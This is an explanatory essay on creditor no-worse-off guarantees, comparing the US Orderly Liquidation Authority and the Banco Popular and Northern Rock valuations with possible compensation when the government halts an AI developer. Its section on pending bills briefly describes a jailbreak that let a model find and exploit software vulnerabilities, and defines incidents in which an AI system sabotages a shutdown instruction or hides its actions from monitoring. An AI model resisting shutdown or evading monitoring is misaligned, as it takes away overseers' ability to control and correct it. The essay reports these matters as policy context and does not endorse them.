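# Creditor no-worse-off guarantees and compensation for investors when government halts an AI developer

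## Who loses money when a government stops an AI developer

A creditor no-worse-off guarantee is a promise that people with claims on a company will get at least what they would have received in a stated alternative, usually an ordinary liquidation. Governments tend to make this promise when they give an official the power to override creditors' normal rights, most often when winding up banks. In the United States, the guarantee is in the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wind up a failing financial company whose collapse threatens financial stability.

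Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are a different sort of business, and no known law or published proposal gives their creditors this protection. Applying the guarantee to them is therefore an analogy, but it now has some practical relevance. In June 2026 a federal order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two commercial models for everyone. In July members of Congress introduced two bills that would let cabinet secretaries issue halt orders, which are binding orders that suspend or forbid the training, internal use or deployment of a model.

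### The people with money at stake

Shareholders own whatever remains after the company has paid its debts, so they take the first loss and keep the gains. Bondholders and banks have lent fixed sums, some secured by a lien on particular assets, such as chips or a building, and others backed only by the company's promise to pay. Equipment lessors own the chips they rent to the developer and can normally recover them if the rent stops, though the resale price may be low if a halt has just removed a large buyer. Cloud providers sell computing capacity, often under very large multi-year contracts.

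A customer that has paid in advance for access is a creditor for the unused part. One that has built a hospital system or a software product around the model may lose far more than its subscription, but supply contracts commonly exclude that kind of loss, so it may have no claim.

Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code is the ordinary American procedure for closing a company that cannot pay everyone. A trustee takes control, sells the assets and distributes the proceeds in a fixed order. Creditors with a lien receive the value of their collateral. The costs of the case come next, followed by certain wages, consumer deposits and taxes, some only up to a cap. Unsecured creditors then share what is left in proportion to their claims. Fines that built up before the case generally rank behind unsecured creditors, and shareholders come last. The amount a claimant would receive from this process is called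 its liquidation value.

An invented example shows how the losses fall. Suppose a developer is worth $60 billion as a working business and owes $21 billion, which leaves its shareholders with $39 billion. Congress permanently bans its main activity. The chips then sell for $5 billion and everything else for $4 billion. The cloud provider also claims $8 billion for capacity that the developer agreed to buy and no longer wants, after allowing for what the provider can earn by letting it to someone else. Ignoring the trustee's own costs, Chapter 7 would divide the $9 billion roughly like this:

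| Party | Claim or stake ($bn) | Receives ($bn) | Loses ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders with a lien on the chips | 8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Wages and taxes with priority | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Unsecured bondholders | 10 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Cloud provider | 8 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Suppliers and prepaid customers | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Shareholders | 39 | 0 | 39.0 |

The sale of their collateral leaves the chip lenders $3 billion short, and that shortfall becomes an unsecured claim. Unsecured claims then total $23 billion, with $3 billion available to pay them, so unsecured creditors receive 13 cents on the dollar. The cloud provider's claim did not exist before the ban and arose when the developer broke the contract. Without that claim, the other unsecured creditors would have received 20 cents on the dollar.

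Receivership differs from Chapter 7, although both put an outsider in charge. In a receivership, a court or statute gives an official legal control of the company, and that official may run it, sell it or close it. How much anyone gets depends on the law under which the official is appointed. OLA, for instance, is a form of receivership with its own statutory guarantee.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which is normally the market value of what the owner lost. The clause can apply to a regulation as well as a physical seizure, but the tests for regulations are much harder for the owner to meet. A claimant also has to show that it lost property, not just profit it hoped to make. The usual federal route, a suit for money in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, is slow, and a company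 short of cash may fail long before judgment.

### Four kinds of halt

A temporary suspension leaves the company with its chips, staff and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) but stops it from using them. Revenue falls while rent, interest and cloud bills continue. Shareholders absorb the loss at first, and creditors lose money only if the company runs out of cash before the order ends. The same order could therefore cause very different losses at a developer with a year's cash and at one with a month's.

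Under a permanent ban, chips and buildings can go to other uses at some price, but the weights of a forbidden model may have no lawful buyer. The nearest current proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced plans on September 3 for a permanent ban on developing and deploying "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their summary defined the term partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the resulting Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a bar on release combined with a pause on advanced development until Congress has set up a federal safety agency. The pause has no end date, so a lender would probably treat it as close to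 a ban.

In a seizure of assets, the government takes possession of weights, chips or premises. The company may survive with what remains, but a lender whose lien covered the seized asset loses its security. In a receivership, the assets stay in the company and a receiver takes control of it. The receiver could end training but keep serving existing customers, which would preserve some value for creditors. Shareholders immediately lose their say in how the company is run, regardless of what they may eventually receive.

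These categories can overlap. A long enough suspension has the same effect as a ban, and it can push a company into Chapter 7 even if no official decided to close it.

### The controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government in effect suspended two AI models, though it did not formally order a suspension. Maldonado describes the events in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an opinion piece that argues for clearer statutory rules. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by taking both models offline for everyone, including Americans.

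The government had learned of a jailbreak (a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards) that would let Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could reproduce it on other models already in use. The company and the department negotiated for about two and a half weeks, and the department withdrew its directive on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for about 100 vetted US institutions, so Anthropic presumably kept losing some sales of that model after the directive ended.

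Maldonado is mostly concerned with users. She notes that British lawmakers pointed to hospitals, companies and researchers who were relying on Fable 5 when it went offline, and she expects careful buyers to spread their work across several suppliers. She does not mention compensation for Anthropic or its customers. Anthropic and the government settled through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government, so the public part of the settlement gives little indication of who might have a claim next time.

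The cause of the losses in this case is also open to dispute. The directive applied to foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign nationals. A government defending a claim could argue that a gap in the company's own systems caused the domestic loss. The company could reply that officials knew, or should have known, that a nationality rule would work as a total shutdown. A compensation rule for losses "caused by" an order would need to specify whether it covers this kind of loss.

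### The two bills of July 23, 2026

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on the ground of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Imminent catastrophic risk is, roughly, a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, through one of several listed kinds of incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

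The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it lasts up to 45 days. While it is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a full written finding and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a fresh finding every time. A developer could therefore lose 135 days before the first renewal. It can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must lift any order once the risk has gone. Courts could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it only on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional.

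The bill neither provides compensation for a halt nor limits or bars it. Its definition of "property" excludes "the loss of value of equity", but this applies only to counting damage towards the $1 billion threshold and does not affect what shareholders might recover. If an official halts a developer on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk without using section 8, the developer may sue for a declaration or an injunction, but the clause does not mention money. The bill also makes large developers pay fees, but only to cover the cost of running a registration scheme, so there is no fund for paying claims.

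It is not certain that a takings suit would survive under the bill. The bill sends all challenges to an order to the federal district court in Washington, and it lets courts hear claims that section 8 is unconstitutional. A takings claimant need not make either argument, because it can accept that the order was lawful and ask only for payment. On a plain reading, the bill does not restrict such a suit, but it does not say so explicitly.

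Lenders might pay more attention to the clause on who must obey an order under the FRONTIER Act. An order binds the developer's successors and assigns, and by default it also covers modified versions of the halted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A creditor that took the weights as collateral, or a buyer that acquired them at a bankruptcy sale, probably could not use them either. The order would therefore reduce the developer's liquidation value as well as its current revenue.

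Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended conduct. The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing, if the companies that hold them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The measures it lists are stopping the model from running, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but not halting training.

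This bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. The company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the petition fails if five days pass without an answer. It can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Meanwhile, it must preserve the model's weights and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order affects them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The order would therefore be a suspension of unknown length rather than a seizure. This bill, too, has no clause that provides, limits or bars compensation. The only sums in its enforcement provisions are penalties on the company of up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

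Neither bill had become law at the start of December 2026. As of September 9, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, listed no action after the bill's July referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act may change a good deal before it advances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The changes they list concern state law, incident reporting and audits, not compensation.

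The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3. If the bill doesn't pass by then, members would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and a Republican president can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because of this divided control.

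Congress is considering a power to halt an AI developer for months or indefinitely, and has left the losses with whoever incurs them. In the invented example above, claimants would gain nothing from a promise to pay what Chapter 7 would have yielded after the ban, because they already received that amount. Restoring everyone to the position they would have held without the ban would cost $59 billion, about two-thirds of it for shareholders. The remaining questions are which losses, if any, should be compensated, what alternative they should be measured against, and who should pay.

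## How the Orderly Liquidation Authority guarantees liquidation value

In 2010, Congress promised creditors of failing financial companies what a Chapter 7 liquidation would have paid them, gave shareholders little or nothing, and made other large financial companies cover any shortfall. Most of the detail is in section 5390 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, which sets out what the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can do once it controls a company and what it then owes creditors.

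### How the FDIC takes control

Before OLA can be used, the Federal Reserve and, in most cases, the FDIC must each recommend it by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and make seven findings, which the U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) lists. They include findings that the business is a "financial company", that it is in default or in danger of default, that no private rescue is available, and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm US financial stability.

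If the company's board does not consent, the Secretary must petition a federal district court. The court has 24 hours to decide and can review only the Secretary's findings that the company is a financial company and that it is in or near default. The FDIC becomes receiver unless the court decides within that time that either finding was arbitrary or capricious.

The FDIC then takes over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. It can sell assets and cancel contracts it considers burdensome. It can also move assets and selected debts into a bridge company, a temporary business that keeps the useful operations going. Creditors left in the receivership keep a right to payment but lose their other rights against the assets. The statute generally bars courts from blocking the receiver's sales and transfers, and limits creditors to money damages. The guarantee limits how much this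 loss of control can cost them.

### The floor and the cap are the same number

Under subsection (a)(7)(B), a creditor "shall, in no event, receive less than" the amount due under subsection (d). Subsection (d)(2) words that amount as a cap, limiting the FDIC's liability to anyone with a claim to what that person would have received if the FDIC had not become receiver and the company had gone through Chapter 7 or a similar state procedure. This amount applies whatever method the FDIC uses, including a bridge company. Customers of a failed broker-dealer have a separate figure for the property it held for them.

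Leaving aside interest after the failure, a creditor must receive at least what it would have received in Chapter 7 and no more than the face value of its claim. But it can insist only on the Chapter 7 amount. If the FDIC raises more than a bankruptcy trustee would have, the guarantee does not give the creditor a share of the extra money.

Any payment above L depends on the FDIC's discretion or on how much money the receivership raises. Subsection (b)(4) requires the FDIC to treat claimants of the same rank equally unless it decides that unequal treatment is necessary to get more for the assets, to reduce losses on their sale, or to continue operations that the receivership or bridge company needs. Even then, every claimant of that rank must receive at least its Chapter 7 amount.

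Subsection (d)(4) lets the FDIC make extra payments to creditors if the Treasury Secretary approves and the FDIC finds the payments necessary or appropriate to minimise its losses as receiver. No claimant can receive more than the face value of its claim. Paying one creditor extra does not oblige the FDIC to pay the others a matching amount, regardless of any other federal law, state law or state constitution. Congress cannot override the federal Constitution by statute, so this clause would not by itself defeat a takings claim.

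The FDIC's main rule on OLA claims (FDIC, 2011) limits its discretion to make extra payments. It rules them out for shareholders, holders of senior debt with a term of more than 360 days, and holders of subordinated debt (debt whose holders have agreed to rank behind ordinary creditors). Extra payments to other general creditors require a majority vote of the FDIC's board, which cannot delegate the decision. The most likely recipients are therefore suppliers and short-term lenders.

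*The FDIC's Final Rule Implementing Certain Provisions of Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2011), a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, argues that the FDIC was unwise to limit its own discretion in this way before a crisis whose nature it could not know, especially as the statute already lets it recover some excess payments. The memorandum also reports that FDIC staff read the restriction as covering payments in the claims process but not the transfer of a debt to a bridge company. The FDIC expects a bridge company to pay its debts in full. On that reading, a long-term bondholder could still recover much more than creditors of the same rank if the FDIC chose to transfer the bonds.

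The U.S. Treasury had the opposite worry in 2018, that the FDIC had too much discretion and could use it to favor some creditors over others. It asked Congress to allow special treatment only for critical suppliers, as in ordinary bankruptcy, but the wider power is still in the statute.

### An example with two creditors

Suppose a failed company has two unsecured creditors of equal rank, A and B, each owed 100. A Chapter 7 liquidation would have raised 80 after costs and paid each of them 40. A runs a computer service that the company uses. The FDIC decides that the receivership depends on this service and pays A 70 towards its old claim to keep the service running.

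B must receive at least 40, but it has no right to 70 or to the average of 55. The FDIC cannot take A's extra 30 out of B's 40, so it needs at least 110 to pay them both. Whether anyone else has to contribute depends on how much the FDIC raises from the company after its own costs.

| FDIC raises | Left after paying A | B can insist on | B probably receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
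| 110 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 130 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

If the FDIC raises only 80, the missing 30 has to come from outside the company's assets. The FDIC ultimately charges large financial companies for whatever it cannot recover elsewhere. If the FDIC raises 130, keeping the service going has brought in more than it cost. B probably receives the remaining 60, because the FDIC's rules divide money in proportion among creditors of the same rank and A already has more than half. The cap limits what B is entitled to claim but does not seem to prevent the FDIC from paying B more.

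If A held a five-year senior bond, the FDIC's rule would forbid paying A 70 under these powers, however useful the payment might be.

### Secured creditors

OLA mostly preserves liens. Under subsection (b)(5), a secured creditor keeps its right to the value of its collateral, and the ordinary ranking of claims applies only to any debt the collateral does not cover. If unsecured creditors receive 40 per cent of their claims, a lender with a claim for 100 and collateral worth 60 would receive the 60, plus 16 on its unsecured claim for the remaining 40, for a total of 76.

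The lender may have to wait, however, because during the first 90 days it needs the FDIC's consent to seize the collateral. The FDIC must agree unless it plans to use, sell or lease the property itself, in which case it must give the lender "adequate protection" against any resulting loss of value. The protection can be cash, a lien on other property, or other relief of equivalent value.

The valuation date can change how much of a creditor's claim is secured. The FDIC first proposed to value collateral on the day it became receiver, but its final rule uses the time when someone proposes to use or sell the property, which is closer to bankruptcy practice. If the collateral loses value quickly, as computer chips may, a later date shifts more of the claim from secured to unsecured.

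### Whether the floor protects shareholders

Shareholders rank last in the FDIC's eleven-rank list. They are paid after emergency loans to the receivership, the receiver's costs, certain debts to the United States, employees' wages and benefits up to a cap, creditors who lost a right of setoff (netting what they owe the company against what it owes them), general creditors, subordinated creditors, senior executives' pay, and interest after the failure. The statute requires the FDIC to ensure that shareholders and unsecured creditors bear losses, and it bars a bridge company from taking on any obligation to shareholders as such.

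The wording of the floor is inconsistent about whether it covers shareholders. Subsection (a)(7)(B) protects a "creditor", which a shareholder ordinarily is not. The condition on unequal treatment in (b)(4) protects "all claimants" of the same rank, and the ranks it refers to include shareholders. A shareholder could therefore argue that it has at least the protection in (b)(4).

This argument would gain shareholders almost nothing in the cases Congress had in mind. A company in default on its debts rarely has anything left for shareholders after paying its creditors, so the Chapter 7 amount guaranteed to them would usually be zero. The U.S. Treasury expected that shareholders would probably lose everything under the FDIC's strategy. But the difference in wording could matter a great deal if Congress copied the text into a law for companies that were solvent when officials stepped in. Even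 a Chapter 7 sale of such a company might leave money for shareholders, who would then have a strong reason to test whether "claimants" included them.

### How a creditor makes a claim

The FDIC publishes a notice telling creditors to file their claims and repeats it one month and two months later. The filing deadline must be at least 90 days after the first notice. The FDIC also writes to every creditor in the company's records. It generally rejects late claims, except from creditors who did not learn of the receivership in time.

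The FDIC then has 180 days to allow or reject each claim, unless the creditor agrees in writing to a longer period. If the FDIC doesn't respond in time, the claim counts as rejected. The creditor then has 60 days to sue in the federal district court where the company had its principal place of business. If it misses this deadline, the rejection becomes final. No court can hear the claim until the creditor has gone through the FDIC's process. Secured creditors who would suffer irreparable harm from waiting can ask the FDIC to decide within 90 days.

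Some claims, such as a guarantee of another company's debt, depend on an event that has not happened yet. The FDIC estimates their value from the probability that the claim will fall due and its likely size. A guarantee of 100 with a one-in-four chance of falling due would become a claim for roughly 25.

Creditors mostly have to file their own claims, including each member of a class action and each lender in a syndicated loan (one that several banks make together), although a bond trustee can file for all its bondholders. Cleary Gottlieb considered the 180-day period very short for a large financial group, and noted that the FDIC had used such a timetable for small and regional banks, which have far simpler accounts.

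### What the rules leave unsaid about the floor

This process establishes how much the failed company owed a creditor, but it includes no method for working out what Chapter 7 would have paid on that debt, which the guarantee depends on. Cleary Gottlieb pointed out that the 2011 rule had no method for calculating this "minimum recovery" and no procedure for challenging the FDIC's figure. The firm expected creditors to sue one at a time, with each court considering the question afresh. That could keep the FDIC in litigation for years and produce different results for creditors in the same position. The memorandum also mentions a concern that the FDIC did not regard the Chapter 7 amount as a true floor, despite the apparently clear text.

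The firm also worried that a costly wind-up could use up the remaining assets before the FDIC had paid the minimum to creditors outside the bridge company, because government loans for the wind-up rank ahead of ordinary creditors. The statute would still require the minimum, but the FDIC could no longer pay it from the company's own assets.

The FDIC knew that creditors wanted more detail, because people who commented on drafts of its 2011 rule had asked it to clarify the "Chapter 7 minimum". The rule's introduction acknowledges the request without answering it, and says that the agency would consider comments outside the scope of the rule in later rulemaking. The FDIC adopted the rule a few days before Cleary Gottlieb published its memorandum.

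Several of the gaps could change the result. Subsection (d)(2) does not specify a valuation date, although the neighbouring provision for broker-dealer customers does. Nor does it specify how long the imaginary trustee would have had to sell the assets, or whether the bankruptcy itself would have damaged the market for them. In the two-creditor example, a rushed sale that raised 50 instead of 80 would lower B's minimum from 40 to 25. The FDIC has a reason to argue for the lower figure, because OLA is available only where an ordinary bankruptcy would have been very damaging, and a more damaging bankruptcy would usually have paid creditors less.

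Contracts raise a similar problem. If the FDIC cancels a contract, it owes only direct damages and nothing for lost profits. If it cancels a lease, the owner can claim rent up to the cancellation but no damages for the rest of the term. In Chapter 7, the owner of leased equipment could usually claim some of that later rent. The owner might argue that the floor entitles it to the difference, while the FDIC could reply that the statute has removed that part of the claim. The text can support either reading, and the 2011 rule does not resolve the question.

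### A promise nobody has used

The government has never used OLA, so the FDIC has never had to calculate the floor in a real case. Valuers in other countries have done similar work after bank failures.

The most recent opportunity to use OLA came during the bank failures of 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed those failures in its July 2025 report, *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. According to the report, OLA was not available for Signature Bank or First Republic Bank, because it excludes insured banks and neither had a parent company. Silicon Valley Bank did have a parent, which went into ordinary bankruptcy. FDIC officials told GAO they could have used OLA for the parent if its bankruptcy had threatened financial stability and the other conditions had been met.

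The rules have changed little since. GAO found that Congress made no substantive revision to OLA between 2020 and January 2025, and that the FDIC completed one OLA rule in that time, on failed broker-dealers. The FDIC was still building its capacity to use OLA. Its inspector general made 17 recommendations in 2023, and the agency had fully addressed seven by March 2025.

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed reducing the number of insured banks that must file plans for their own failure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). The law firm Freshfields says the separate requirement for large bank holding companies to plan for bankruptcy stays as it is for now. Neither requirement sets the amount that OLA guarantees to creditors.

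### What does not carry over to an AI developer

The most obvious obstacle to using OLA for an AI developer is that it covers only financial companies, which broadly means businesses whose main activities are financial. A company that trains and sells AI models would not qualify, however much it had borrowed and even if its failure would seriously harm its lenders. Congress would have to write a new law to cover it.

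A takeover of an AI developer would also have a different purpose. The FDIC has to get as much as it reasonably can for the assets, and can use a bridge company to keep a profitable business running while it looks for a buyer. A halt order may forbid the activity that makes the assets valuable. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an order would also bind the developer's successors, so moving the model to a bridge company would not free it for use. A receiver could still sell chips and buildings, but it would have much less of value to sell than the FDIC has at a bank holding company with healthy subsidiaries.

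Lenders to the largest banks have also had more warning. The Federal Reserve requires those banks' holding companies to issue long-term debt that can absorb losses, and the FDIC has said it expects its holders to take losses if the company fails. The U.S. Treasury described this debt as essential to the FDIC's strategy. Lenders to an AI developer have no comparable notice that they should expect to bear the cost of a government halt.

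The most important difference is the company's condition when the government intervenes. OLA requires a finding that the company is in default or in danger of it, so its creditors were probably going to lose money anyway, and their recovery in Chapter 7 is a reasonable estimate of what they would have had without the FDIC. An AI developer may be paying all its debts on time until the day of the halt order. Without government action, its creditors would have expected payment in full and its shareholders would have owned a valuable business.

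Copying the statute word for word would not cover this loss. Subsection (d)(2) bases the guaranteed amount on what a claimant would have received if the FDIC had not become receiver. That comparison excludes the receivership but keeps everything else the government has done. In a law for AI developers, the same wording would keep the halt order in the comparison, so the guaranteed amount would be the liquidation value of a company that could no longer use its models. Congress would have to decide whether to exclude the order too, and whether to value a solvent company in liquidation or as a working business.

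## How valuers have tested no-worse-off promises

Because OLA has never been used, the practical evidence comes from Europe. The two best-documented cases are Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017, and Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that the government nationalised in 2008. In both cases, the valuer concluded that the investors who had lost money were owed no compensation. Banco Popular's assets would not have covered the debts ranking ahead of those investors under any scenario the valuer tried. The Northern Rock result depended largely on what the word "withdrawn" meant in the legislation.

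### The European rule

In the European Union, "resolution" is the procedure for dealing with a failing bank outside ordinary insolvency. The Single Resolution Board runs it for the euro area's largest banks. Under the "no creditor worse off" rule, an independent valuer compares what creditors and shareholders received in resolution with what they would have received in insolvency (Single Resolution Board, 2018). Anyone who did worse is entitled to the difference. The money would come from the Single Resolution Fund, which banks finance.

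The European rule settles several questions the American statute leaves open. It clearly covers shareholders as well as creditors, and it requires a separate valuation after the event, with a published method. The Single Resolution Board (2020) sets out that method in its decision on Banco Popular. The valuer must assume that the bank entered insolvency at the time of the resolution decision, and must disregard any extraordinary public financial support. The valuer can use only facts that someone could reasonably have known on that date, and must deduct the costs of the insolvency. If investors received something later, the valuer discounts it to the same date before making the comparison.

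### What a liquidation of Banco Popular would have paid

On 7 June 2017, the Board cancelled Banco Popular's shares and wrote down or converted two classes of loss-absorbing debt, Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 instruments. It then sold the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. Holders of the shares and of both classes of debt lost their entire investment. Because depositors and other creditors took no losses, the only question under the guarantee was whether those holders would have recovered anything in a Spanish liquidation.

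The Board gave this work to the accounting firm Deloitte, which started in June 2017 and delivered its report a year later. Deloitte began with assets of €126.3 billion on the bank's books. It reasoned that the bank could not pay its debts as they fell due, so insolvency would have led to an unplanned liquidation with no minimum price for the assets. With more time, a liquidator could have held a more orderly sale and probably raised more, but senior creditors would have objected to a long wait because they were unlikely to be paid for the delay. Deloitte therefore tested liquidations lasting 18 months, three years and seven years, each with a best and a worst case, and considered anything longer unreasonable.

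| Length of liquidation | Raised from assets (€bn) | Loss to ordinary unsecured creditors (€bn) | Loss as share of their claims | Paid to shareholders and Tier 1 and 2 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 95.1–99.3 | 14–8 | 54–33% | 0 |
| 3 years | 97.6–101.5 | 11.5–5.8 | 44–24% | 0 |
| 7 years | 100.5–104.1 | 8.5–3.3 | 33–13% | 0 |

In Deloitte's best case, the ordinary unsecured creditors were still €3.3 billion short. The Tier 1 and Tier 2 holders ranked immediately behind them, so a liquidator who raised about 3 per cent more would have started to repay those holders. Shareholders were much further from being paid, because about €2 billion of Tier 1 and Tier 2 claims, a small amount of interest, and €8.6 billion owed to other companies in the group also ranked ahead of them. On Deloitte's figures, a liquidator would have needed roughly €14 billion more than in the best case before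 shareholders received anything.

Some of Deloitte's assumptions favoured the investors. It used the European Commission's spring 2017 economic forecast and did not allow for the damage that liquidating one of Spain's main banks might have done to other banks and the Spanish economy. That damage could have reduced recoveries further. OLA leaves open whether to count such effects.

The sale to Santander also supports the result. Santander paid one euro for the bank, even though the bank no longer owed anything on its Tier 1 and Tier 2 instruments. If a buyer would pay only a euro for the working business, breaking it up would probably have left little for shareholders. Investors did complain about the price, and it may have been below full value because the sale was completed the day after the European Central Bank declared the bank to be failing.

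### The investors' objections

The Board published its preliminary decision and most of the valuation in August 2018, then invited affected investors to comment. It received 2,856 submissions. In March 2020, two years and nine months after the resolution, the Board confirmed that it would pay no compensation.

Many investors had argued that Banco Popular was solvent, that its supervisors had failed, or that the sale price was too low. The rule takes the insolvency as given, so the Board did not consider these arguments at this stage. They challenged the decision to intervene and could not change the estimate of what investors would have received in insolvency. For the same reason, an investor who believed the bank should have survived could not use the compensation process to claim what its survival would have been worth.

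Other objections concerned Deloitte's independence. The Board had hired the firm on 23 May 2017, two weeks before the resolution, after a competition among six firms that already had framework contracts with it. Deloitte valued the bank before the resolution, when it made an early estimate of what investors would receive in insolvency, and again afterwards. Investors said the second valuation would simply ratify the first. The Board answered that the two had different purposes, that the later one used more detailed information, and that the rules allowed the same firm to do both.

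Deloitte had also audited Santander, the buyer, and the Spanish audit regulator had fined it €1 million over its audit of Santander's 2011 accounts. After the resolution, Deloitte advised Santander on integrating Banco Popular and built a system for tracking claims by Popular's former investors. The Board accepted Deloitte's assurance that no information had passed between these projects and the valuation. It added that Santander could neither gain nor lose from the result, since any compensation would come from the Single Resolution Fund.

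That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about Santander, but it does little to answer the complaint that the Board chose and paid the valuer while being responsible for any compensation. The Board pointed to the tender, a fee it considered reasonable, and the fact that it gave Deloitte no instructions about method. The arrangement does not show that Deloitte was biased, but a legislature that wanted claimants to trust the figure could remove the objection at little cost by letting a court or another body choose the valuer.

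### What the EU courts decided

Investors first challenged the resolution itself. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed their actions in June 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). In separate cases, investors challenged the refusal to pay compensation. Laura Molina Fernández, a former shareholder, argued that Deloitte was not independent, that its valuation contained errors, and that the valuation was based on a false account of the bank's finances.

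The General Court dismissed these challenges too, on 22 November 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023), the judges rejected the complaints about the valuer's independence and the investors' right to be heard, approved Deloitte's method, and found no "manifest errors" in its valuation of the assets. They also found no breach of the investors' property rights, because insolvency would have produced the same result as resolution. Euronews (2023) called the case the first major test of whether the EU's bank resolution rules were lawful.

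"Manifest errors" is a lenient standard. In Molina Fernández's case, the General Court (Tribunal General de la Unión Europea, 2023) explained that case law limits how closely it can review complex economic assessments. A claimant would generally need to find a serious mistake, not just offer a different but defensible estimate. The ruling therefore supports Deloitte's work without establishing that its figures were the best available.

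In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Banco Popular* (2025) that investors who had sued Banco Popular before its resolution, to cancel a transaction or obtain damages, could enforce the resulting rights against Santander. The ruling does not affect the insolvency valuation, but it means that some people who received nothing under the guarantee may still recover money through claims they started before the resolution.

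### What Parliament told Northern Rock's valuer to assume

Northern Rock ran out of cash while it still had assets. In September 2007, news that it had sought emergency support from the Bank of England set off a run, and depositors withdrew £4.45 billion within days. By the end of the year, the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29 billion of its liabilities. No buyer would take over Northern Rock without continued public help. The government nationalised it on 22 February 2008, when its ordinary shares had a market price of 90 pence each, or about £379 million in total.

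The British guarantee promised shareholders the value of their shares immediately before the transfer, calculated under assumptions set by law, whereas the later European guarantee compares what shareholders received with what they would have received in an insolvency. The Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011) sets out the British assumptions. Under the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, the valuer had to assume that all financial assistance from the Bank of England and the Treasury "has been withdrawn", and that no more would follow apart from the Bank's ordinary market operations. The Treasury's compensation order also required the valuer to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure.

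The Treasury appointed Andrew Caldwell as valuer in September 2008, after a competitive tender and a recommendation from an expert committee. He consulted the public, and the valuation took longer than he had expected, at least partly because information was slow to arrive. In March 2010 he announced that the shares were worth nothing. When some shareholders asked him to reconsider, he reviewed the valuation and reached the same figure in October 2010, two years and seven months after nationalisation.

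### Whether the assumptions were fair

Shareholders had gone to court before Caldwell finished. *Northern Rock judicial review claim fails*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes their argument that he should have been free to value the shares without these assumptions. Their case was stronger than that of Banco Popular's shareholders in one respect, because the High Court accepted that Northern Rock's assets had exceeded its liabilities at all relevant times and that its loan book was of good quality. The government had charged premium rates for its support and might eventually sell the bank at a profit. The shareholders said the assumptions meant valuing a sound company at fire-sale prices.

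The High Court and the Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in 2009. According to the Upper Tribunal, the High Court reasoned that Northern Rock had survived on loans that the Bank of England could recall at any moment and that no one else would have made. If the Bank had recalled them, the company would have gone straight into administration. The government had lent the money to protect the banking system and had no duty to shareholders to continue. The court saw nothing unfair in compensating them on the basis that would have applied in September 2007, before the support began. If the law had included the value of the support in their compensation, taxpayers would have paid to keep the shares valuable and then paid for that value again when buying them.

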